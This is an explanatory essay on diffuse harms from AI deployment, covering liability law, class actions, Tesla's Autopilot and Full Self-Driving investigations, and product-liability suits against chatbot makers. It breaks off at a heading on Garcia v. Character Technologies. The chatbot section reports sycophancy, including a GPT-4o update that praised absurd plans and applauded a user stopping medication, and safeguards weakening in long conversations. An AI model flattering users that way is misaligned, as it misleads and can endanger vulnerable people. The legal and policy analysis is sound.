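# Diffuse harms from AI deployment: defective products, consumer losses and layoffs

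## What a diffuse harm is and why courts find it hard

A diffuse harm falls on many people, so that the total is large while each person's share may be small or hard to trace. Examples include air pollution and an overcharge of a few dollars on every phone bill. Artificial intelligence readily produces such harms because one program can do the work of thousands of clerks, drivers or salespeople, and any flaw in it is repeated wherever it is used. Companies that build or use these systems have so far faced product liability suits, consumer protection orders, competition cases and a few new laws on reporting layoffs. How well each of these legal measures works depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

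### Three patterns

A shared defect is a flaw present in every copy of a product. If a car's driver-assistance software misreads a certain kind of junction, every car running that version misreads it. The harm to a single victim can be severe or even fatal. The harm overall is still diffuse because the crashes happen in different towns over several years, and each looks like an ordinary accident until somebody compares the records.

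A repeated error harms people through decisions rather than objects. A company or an agency runs the same program over millions of bills, rents or applications, and the program charges a little too much or rejects some people it should have accepted. Most victims lose money rather than health. Many never learn of the loss. A tenant, for example, usually can't see what rent the landlord would have asked without the software.

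A market loss can fall on people who have never dealt with the AI system. An employer might lay off half its call centre staff after buying software that answers customers' questions, or a translator might find that clients now pay half the old rate. The software may work as its maker promised, and every contract involved may be lawful.

Much of the policy literature discusses *systemic risk*, which differs from diffuse harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) draws on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to identify four features of systemic risk: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections through which one failure sets off others. A run on the banks has all four. Ten million small overcharges may have only the first, because the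 total harm is the sum of the individual losses. The two ideas overlap when many institutions rely on one model, which Hacker and colleagues treat as a single point of failure because a bias in it can distort hiring, lending and content moderation together. The term is also used loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists labour market impacts under systemic risks, although a wave of layoffs need not involve one failure setting off others.

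### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

A society can make companies take care by letting victims sue after they are harmed (liability), or by setting rules in advance and punishing breaches (regulation). *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four factors.

One is knowledge of the risk. The party running an activity often knows its dangers, and the cost of avoiding them, better than an official does. That favours liability, because the threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to whoever knows most. But victims need some knowledge too. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of people who breathe an odourless carcinogen without knowing that anyone is harming them. The state may then be the better enforcer. The overcharged tenant is in much the same position.

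Liability also deters less when the injurer can't pay. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so a possible $500 million judgment deters it no more than a $5 million one. The chance of escaping suit weakens deterrence in the same way. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains that a suit may never come because the harm is hard to trace to its source or because it is "highly dispersed".

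Liability and regulation also differ in what they cost to run. Liability has an advantage because courts and lawyers cost money only when harm occurs, while inspectors draw salaries all year. Harm to very large numbers of people can reverse this. Shavell argues that when industrial pollution continuously affects millions of people, measuring each victim's damages is likely to cost more than the alternatives, even through class actions. After weighing all four factors, Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident and that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation.

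A little algebra shows how the factors interact. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *a*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *a*(*x*) × *h*. But a company with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *p*, minimises

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *p* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

If *p* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the company bears less than the full harm and spends too little on care. (Shavell's notation differs slightly.) A regulator can order a level of care directly, so *p* and *y* don't affect it. But the regulator cannot see each company's *h*, and in the model it has to set one standard for all. Companies with below-average risks then spend too much on care, and riskier ones spend too little.

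Using both regulation and liability usually works better than using either alone. The regulatory standard sets a minimum, and fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies above it, so the regulator can set a lower minimum than it would need without liability. But Shavell shows that when *p* or *y* is low enough, no company exceeds the minimum and liability adds nothing to regulation, a limit that matters for diffuse harm.

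### Ten million people who lose $20 each

Suppose a billing program overcharges 10 million customers by $20 each, or $200 million in all. Few of them would sue alone over $20. Testing that would have caught the error costs $50 million, so it would leave society $150 million better off. But if the company expects to pay for only 5% of the harm, or $10 million, through scattered complaints and refunds, skipping the tests is cheaper for it.

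The textbook solution is to raise the damages. If *p* is the fraction of the harm for which the company pays, a court multiplies each award by 1/*p*. Here 1/*p* is 20, so a customer who recovers gets $400. The 500,000 customers who recover then cost the company $200 million, equal to the harm it caused, so testing saves it money. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, built a theory of punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) on this rule. They argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

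American courts mostly require reprehensible or intentional conduct before they award punitive damages, so an honest billing error would bring none, however few customers noticed it. Calandrillo (2012) criticizes this requirement because a defendant who has escaped earlier claims by luck is as underdeterred as one who hid the evidence. The US Supreme Court has also said, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. An appeals court allowed a higher ratio in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), where two motel guests with bedbug bites won $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages, about 37 times as much. It upheld the award partly because the motel might otherwise have escaped punishment when each claim was so small. But the motel had knowingly rented out infested rooms, so its conduct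 met the usual requirement for punitive damages.

If nobody sues, *p* is zero and no multiplier helps. A multiplier also changes the *p* it was calculated from. If the prospect of $400 leads half of the customers to sue instead of one in twenty, the company pays $2 billion for a $200 million error. Combining all the claims in a single suit avoids both problems, because *p* is then close to 1 and ordinary damages are enough.

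### What a victim has to prove

Most private claims for injury belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. The ordinary rule in tort is negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

The gap between the two rules widens with scale. If a company takes every reasonable precaution and its program still makes one harmful mistake in every 100,000 decisions, it will have 1,000 victims after 100 million decisions. Under negligence, the company owes them nothing. Shavell points out that its prices then leave out the remaining harm, so it sells more of the product than would be best for society. Under strict liability, the company has to compensate all 1,000 victims, and its prices include that cost.

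Product liability mixes the two rules. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how American courts came to recognise three sorts of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, like a hairline crack in one soda bottle. Liability for it is strict.
- A design defect lies in the blueprint, so every unit has it.
- A failure to warn is silence about a risk that users would not notice for themselves.

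Copies of a program do not vary the way manufactured bottles do, so plaintiffs suing over AI will nearly always allege a bad design or a missing warning rather than a manufacturing flaw.

Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if an ordinary consumer would consider it unreasonably dangerous. Under the risk-utility test, which most US courts now use in some form for design claims, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. A stricter version requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the benefits and reduces the risk, though Sharkey notes that this version has not spread widely. For a large language model, meeting this requirement could mean paying experts to show that a safer model was feasible, which few individual users could afford.

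All of this assumes that the AI system is a product. Courts have traditionally distinguished products from services, and physical things from ideas. A federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten the wrong mushrooms, because it regarded the book's contents as thought and expression. Other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Judges in the social media cases have disagreed on whether an app is a product. Sharkey, who favours product liability for AI, would replace the tangibility test with one based on mass production and the risk of widespread harm. That test would cover a general chatbot, but perhaps not a model tuned for a single law firm. The European Union has classified software as a product by directive.

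The plaintiff must also show causation, usually with a probability above 50%. Good evidence about a group may not show whether any one member was harmed. Suppose a sound program would have refused 10,000 loan applicants, and a faulty one refuses those 10,000 and 2,000 more. If nobody can identify the extra 2,000, each refused applicant has a one-in-six chance of being among them, and all 12,000 lose. If the faulty program had refused 25,000 in total, each would have a 60% chance and all of them would win. The lender would then have to compensate 10,000 people whom a sound program would also have refused.

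Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which everyone recovers their loss times the probability that the defendant caused it. The 12,000 applicants would each get a sixth of their loss, and the lender would pay for 2,000 refusals in total, the number it caused. Some courts have accepted a version of this where several firms sold the same harmful product and nobody could tell which firm's product had hurt which person. Those courts divided the damages by market share, but they have been reluctant to go much further.

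Many victims of AI systems lose only money. Product liability usually does not cover pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. When a digger cuts a power cable, a factory whose machines burn out can generally recover damages, but shops that only lose a day's trade generally cannot. Courts draw the line there because lost trade can spread from business to business with no obvious limit. Product liability is therefore well suited to a shared defect that injures people, but victims of an overcharge have to look to contract, competition law or consumer statutes, such as the ban on unfair practices that the US Federal Trade Commission enforces. A worker replaced by a program usually has no claim against the program's maker.

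In US federal courts a plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's name-matching program had made the same error for 8,185 people, wrongly flagging them as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue over the false flags because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same flag in their files, but nobody outside the bureau had seen it, so the Court found no concrete harm.

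### Class actions, and what AI does to them

A class action lets one or a few people sue for everyone with the same complaint. It combines ten million claims of $20 into one of $200 million, which is worth a lawyer's time. It also spreads the cost of proof, which can be high with AI because plaintiffs may need access to the program, experiments on it, and statisticians to answer the other side's. Even a valid $50,000 claim is not worth bringing alone if the experts cost $90,000.

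A judge first has to certify the class. Its members must share a common question, and in most suits for money the common questions must outweigh the individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Store managers across the country had made the decisions at their own discretion, and the Court saw nothing that tied the decisions together.

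If Wal-Mart had ranked its employees with one program, the women would have had a better argument for suing as a class. Experts can test a single program for bias, and its design and the company's choice to use it are the same for every class member. So AI makes class actions easier where it replaces many separate human judgments with one system. Defendants can reply that the software only makes recommendations, which people remain free to reject. If the evidence supports this, the case again involves thousands of separate decisions.

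But AI can make a class harder to certify when it replaces something uniform. A broker that used to give every customer the same leaflet may now offer a chatbot, which holds a different conversation with each. Developers also build some randomness into language models, so two customers who type the same words can get different advice. If customers claim the broker deceived them, a court may have to look at what the chatbot told each one. Human salespeople also vary what they say, though, so replacing them with a chatbot may not make a class any harder to certify.

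Legislators can affect how much people's claims have in common by choosing which act to make unlawful. A claim about how a developer trained its model concerns one course of conduct common to everyone downstream, while a claim about the model's answers concerns millions of separate events. A statute can also forbid the use of a tool outright, so that the result for each person does not matter. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant in Massachusetts argued that a video interview scored by AI amounted to a lie detector test, which state law forbids employers to require. On that theory, everyone who took the interview has the same claim, whether or not they were hired, though standing is likely to be the weak point.

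Class actions don't help customers who have agreed to arbitration clauses that waive them. US courts now enforce these clauses, so each customer is left with a separate $20 dispute.

### How poorly such harms are counted

Nobody has a good total for the diffuse harm that AI causes. The main public records are incident databases, which are better suited to recording single events than diffuse harm. For *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged three of these databases into a set of 9,001 incidents since 2016. They then studied the 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event. Two language models did most of the classification, and people checked a sample. Excluding seven incidents, they classified the harm as arising from the system's own capabilities in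 1,107 cases, from its interaction with people in 472, and from systemic effects on society in 315 (about 17%).

That figure could be far above or below the share of harm that is diffuse. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode, with its later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident, so a program that overcharges ten million people counts the same as a chatbot that abuses one student. A flaw in every car of a model line would normally fall under capabilities, although the harm is highly diffuse. The databases also depend on press coverage, so they miss harms that journalists didn't notice, and the sample leaves out companies that do not file with the Commission, including OpenAI.

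Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In their filings, they named the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as the supply of reliable information or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this gap exists because harms to the public at large rarely give any one person a legal claim, and so rarely become a cost that investors would want to hear about. They examined filings rather than costs, so some companies may have borne a cost without disclosing it.

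## Tesla's driver assistance: one defect in two million cars

Tesla has sold two systems that do part of the driving. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which follows the lane markings, with a cruise control that slows for the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving costs extra and also responds to traffic lights and stop signs, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets. Despite their names, both are Level 2 systems on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and take over as soon as something goes wrong.

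The alleged defect in Autopilot is that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. On most roads Autopilot works well enough that drivers have little to do and stop watching. To check that drivers were paying attention, Tesla relied mainly on sensing the slight pull of a hand on the steering wheel, and the car gave a warning if it sensed none. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, concluded that these checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving.

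NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) compared Autopilot with similar systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. In the other cars NHTSA tested, drivers could adjust the steering by hand and lane-keeping would then resume on its own. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted, which could discourage people from steering at all. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas rival makers generally used words such as "assist" or "team".

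This is an alleged design defect, shared by about two million cars.

### 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road, and widened the investigation in June 2022. It reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or just before. It excluded 489 of them. Another driver was at fault in 165 of those, 131 had too little data, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash. Most of the other excluded crashes involved an early version of Full Self-Driving.

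That left 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These included all 13 fatal crashes in which NHTSA found that misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, which killed 14 people. In another 145, the car lost traction, often on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have turned the wheel just enough to cancel Autosteer without noticing that it had switched off. The cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted out of its lane at speed.

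For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. In 59 of them, the driver would have had at least five seconds, and in 19 of those, at least ten. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's actions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

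These figures are good evidence that the drivers were not watching the road, but weaker evidence that Autopilot was the reason, since drivers looking at their phones also crash ordinary cars and NHTSA had no matched group of drivers without Autopilot. Its finding of a defect relies on the comparison with rival systems and on the fact that the drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's own attention checks.

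Thirteen fatal crashes among 2,031,220 cars is about one for every 156,000 cars, over more than five years. NHTSA could see a pattern in so few crashes partly because it has required manufacturers since 2021 to report serious crashes that happen with driver-assistance systems on. It gathered reports of 510 of the 956 crashes through this rule.

Tesla's crash data is incomplete. The company mostly learns of a crash when airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. The car also needs a working antenna and a signal to report the crash. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed. The public has even less information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes from federal filings in November 2026 and questioned how much anyone can learn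 from partly redacted records.

### A recall by software update

NHTSA took its findings to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall covering all its US cars with Autopilot. In a recall the maker has to tell owners about a safety defect and fix it free of charge. Here no car had to visit a garage, because Tesla sent the fix as a software update. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis and presented the recall as a way to resolve the investigation, though its filing conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". As NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out, the update had five parts:

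- An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who turns the wheel by accident cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably.
- Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- Closer monitoring in the moments after a driver turns Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whose inattention has repeatedly forced it to shut off.
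- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. On the same day, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update worked (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

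NHTSA had several reasons to doubt that the recall update was enough. It knew of 20 crashes, of the same three types, in cars that already had the update. Engineers at its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could switch it on or off even while driving. Tesla had also changed the closer monitoring after releasing it. It had released separate updates to reduce skids and turn-lane collisions, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them.

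Twenty crashes in about four months do not show that the update failed, because even a fix that halved the crash rate would leave some crashes. Judging whether the update worked requires knowing how many miles the cars drove, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, and with and without the update. No decision closing the inquiry was known as of early December 2026.

A software recall can reach most of two million cars with the same defect within weeks, and it costs the maker very little per car. But the maker can later change the fix just as easily, so the regulator has to keep checking the cars' software. In the European Union, a maker can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces. A recall prevents only future harm and pays nothing to people who have already been in a crash.

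### Full Self-Driving

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving crashes in glare and other poor visibility. Tesla started to remove radar from its cars in 2021, so the system depends entirely on cameras. It is supposed to detect when their view is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which TTNews noted could lead to a recall.

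NHTSA opened a further investigation in October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million cars. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) is based on 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. The most common violations were driving through a red light and moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, as one would expect when every car runs the same program. Tesla has since taken steps to correct the problem there.

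NHTSA's concern about Full Self-Driving differs from its concern about Autopilot, which was that drivers had stopped watching. A driver using Full Self-Driving may be watching closely and still have no time to react if the car stops at a red light and then pulls out into the junction. NHTSA accepts that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", but it wants to know whether these sudden moves leave a driver any chance to supervise.

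NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations and was getting through about 300 a day. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*. The investigation still appears to be at its preliminary stage.

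### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

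Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and oversold what it could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame, and that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. It also said no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

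In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million in all and added punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's bill was therefore:

33% × $129 million = $42.6 million in compensation

$42.6 million + $200 million in punitive damages = $242.6 million

Lawyers call such a division comparative fault. A maker can be liable even when the user behaved badly, because product law requires it to design for foreseeable misuse, and NHTSA had described the misuse of Autopilot as foreseeable. How much the maker owes also depends on the state. In Florida each defendant pays only its own share, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. McGee had settled with them before the trial. Some other states let a victim recover the whole sum from any one defendant, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. This can matter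 a great deal to the victim, because few drivers have tens of millions of dollars.

Fault sharing also affects deterrence, because a company that pays only a third of each loss has less reason to spend money on attention checks, much as if only a third of its victims sued. The counterargument is that drivers also need a reason to be careful, and they would have less of one if Tesla always paid in full. Fault sharing is hardest on drivers who are themselves hurt. Under a 2023 Florida law, a person who is more than half to blame for their own injuries recovers nothing, so a driver in McGee's position who was injured in a crash today would have no claim against Tesla.

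The accelerator argument will come up again. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported a case that NHTSA is also investigating. An override usually strengthens the maker's defence, because the car was responding to the driver pressing the accelerator. The defence is weaker if the driver reasonably believed the car would brake anyway.

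Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award and bring Tesla's total to 5.7 times its share of the compensation. Under Polinsky and Shavell's proposed deterrence rule, that total would be right if Tesla had to pay in only about one comparable case in six. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it is probably well below 100%, because Tesla won two Autopilot trials before California juries in 2023 and has settled other cases. The Miami jury was judging Tesla's conduct and did not make this calculation.

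The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. They asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's three-to-one cap.

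If the court sets the limit at three times Tesla's share, or about $128 million, the total would fall to about $170 million. The jury's $200 million is within the limit if the court instead triples the full $129 million, which gives $387 million. No ruling on the appeal has emerged. Tom Leek, a Florida senator, proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but he can bring it back in a later session.

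### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's broader reply to its critics is that its cars are safer with the technology than without it. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, and one for every 993,000 miles in its cars without it. Tesla has also always said that the driver must stay alert, which helped it in an investor lawsuit over Elon Musk's statements about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) quotes the judges' view that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". The judges read Musk as claiming only that a driver is safer with the technology than without it.

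Even that more modest claim needs a fair comparison, and miles per crash do not provide one. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer than in towns. Suppose that any car, with or without assistance, crashes once in 5 million miles on highways and once in 1 million miles on city streets. The assistance then has no effect at all on safety. But if drivers turn it on mainly on highways, the averages look like this:

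| | Highway miles | City miles | Expected crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance on | 9 million | 1 million | 2.8 | 3.6 million |
| Assistance off | 3 million | 7 million | 7.6 | 1.3 million |

A useless system appears to make driving nearly three times safer. Differences between drivers can mislead in the same way, because middle-aged owners of new cars crash less than teenagers in old ones. Drivers may also switch the system off in bad weather, so more of the difficult miles are driven manually. And when a driver grabs the wheel in time to avoid a crash, the system's failure doesn't show up in the crash data.

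Comparisons with the national average can also mislead because Tesla's published rates mostly count crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy. If the national figure counts every crash that police record, and airbags deploy in only 18% of those, ordinary cars will look more than five times as dangerous as Teslas even if their true crash rates are the same. A sound study would count the same type of crash for both groups and match the roads, weather, cars and drivers. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's figures.

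None of this shows that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. But under the risk-utility test, a product that prevents more crashes than it causes can still be defective if a modest change, such as a better check on the driver's attention, would have prevented some of the crashes it did cause. NHTSA similarly looked at whether an attentive driver would have avoided each crash, rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates.

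### Buyers who were not hurt

Many more people bought Full Self-Driving than crashed with it, and some say they never got what they paid for. In October 2016 Musk announced that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for full self-driving, and Tesla put the same claim on its website. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for self-driving packages on a new Model S. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in some cars whose owners had bought Full Self-Driving. The loss LoSavio claims is purely economic, so he sued mainly under California's consumer protection and fraud laws.

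Early in the case, in 2023, a judge sent a group of owners to individual arbitration because they had accepted an arbitration clause when they bought their cars. The Star's *Tesla scores Autopilot victory as judge rules owners must use arbitration* (2023) reported that Tesla would no longer face class claims on behalf of much larger groups. The remaining class included only Californians who had bought their cars before the clause took effect in May 2017 or had opted out of it.

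In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified that smaller class in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). She found that class members would have little interest in suing alone, given the size of each loss and the cost of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had delivered nothing of value, so everyone in the class should get their money back.

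The main dispute was over who had seen the claim about hardware. Lin reasoned that nearly all buyers must have seen it, because Tesla runs no traditional advertising and has no independent dealers, and people go to its website to find out what the package does. Tesla produced traffic data showing that only about 14,000 of the site's more than 11 million visitors in December 2019 opened the Autopilot page. Lin was not persuaded, since most visitors were not there to buy Full Self-Driving.

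Tesla also pointed to warnings on its website that self-driving features were subject to "validation and regulatory approval", and to its manuals, which described the technology as driver assistance. Lin answered that a buyer could believe these warnings and still believe that the car had the necessary hardware. There was also evidence that Tesla had never applied for the California approval these features would need.

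The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the class certification on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the statement, which left too many individual questions about what each buyer saw. The court did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone. LoSavio's own case continues, as does a related suit from June 2026, whose *Class Action Complaint* (2026) cites the same announcement by Musk. The ruling is still a serious obstacle for buyers, who lost the right to sue together because Tesla made the claim on a web page that some of them may not have read.

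A state agency can act against a misleading name without finding out which customers relied on it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 an administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department held off to give Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. The department dropped the suspension in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Buyers got no refunds from the case, and Tesla has since asked a court to set aside the finding against it.

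## ChatGPT and Character.AI: lawsuits that treat chatbots as defective products

Since October 2024, dozens of families and users in the United States have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. They say conversations caused the harm, rather than a collision as in the Tesla cases, and link the chatbots to suicides, delusions and, in a few cases, violence. State governments began filing their own suits in 2026. Many plaintiffs argue that the chatbot is a product with a design defect that every user encounters and that seriously injures a few.

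### The alleged defects

The first alleged defect is a tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy and which comes from training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer asks people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that program. If people prefer the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time, the chatbot can end up agreeing far more often than that, because training pushes it towards whichever answer scores higher.

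On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. Within days users were posting conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May it explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

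The episode gives plaintiffs useful evidence that a chatbot's readiness to agree depends on choices its developer can reverse in days. It is weaker evidence about any particular death. Adam Raine, whose parents brought the best-known suit against OpenAI, died two weeks before the update came out. Withdrawing the update also returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model that plaintiffs say was defective from the start. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises seven suits from November 2025, which allege that OpenAI released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

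Plaintiffs also object to the chatbot's human manner and its memory. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI argues that first-person pronouns and emotive language give ChatGPT human characteristics it does not have. In 2024, OpenAI added a memory feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Florida objects that the feature reinforces whatever people have confided and draws them further in. In its account of the April update, OpenAI conceded that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Both features also have ordinary uses. For example, a student may want a tutor that remembers which topics were hard, and a jury applying the risk-utility test would have to count that benefit.

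The last alleged defect is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. This is likely because the model writes each reply in light of the conversation so far, and weeks of intimate talk can outweigh its training. If lonely or distressed people tend to have the longest conversations, the safeguards are least reliable for the people who most need them.

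### 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) puts the number at 630,000, based on a later figure of 900 million users.

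These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan at some point in 2023, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them, even if it has no effect on anyone. The weekly figure of 1.2 million doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped those people or made them worse. Multiplying it by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will be counted in more than one week.

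The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who were not suicidal, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

Measuring harm would require comparing similar people in distress who used different versions of the chatbot, or none. OpenAI has the conversations but generally doesn't know what happened to the users afterwards, while health authorities record deaths without knowing who was talking to a chatbot. Until somebody links these records, the evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases.

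The figures still matter in court because a company that counts about a million such users a week will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before October 2025, and most of the deaths in the early suits happened before then.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

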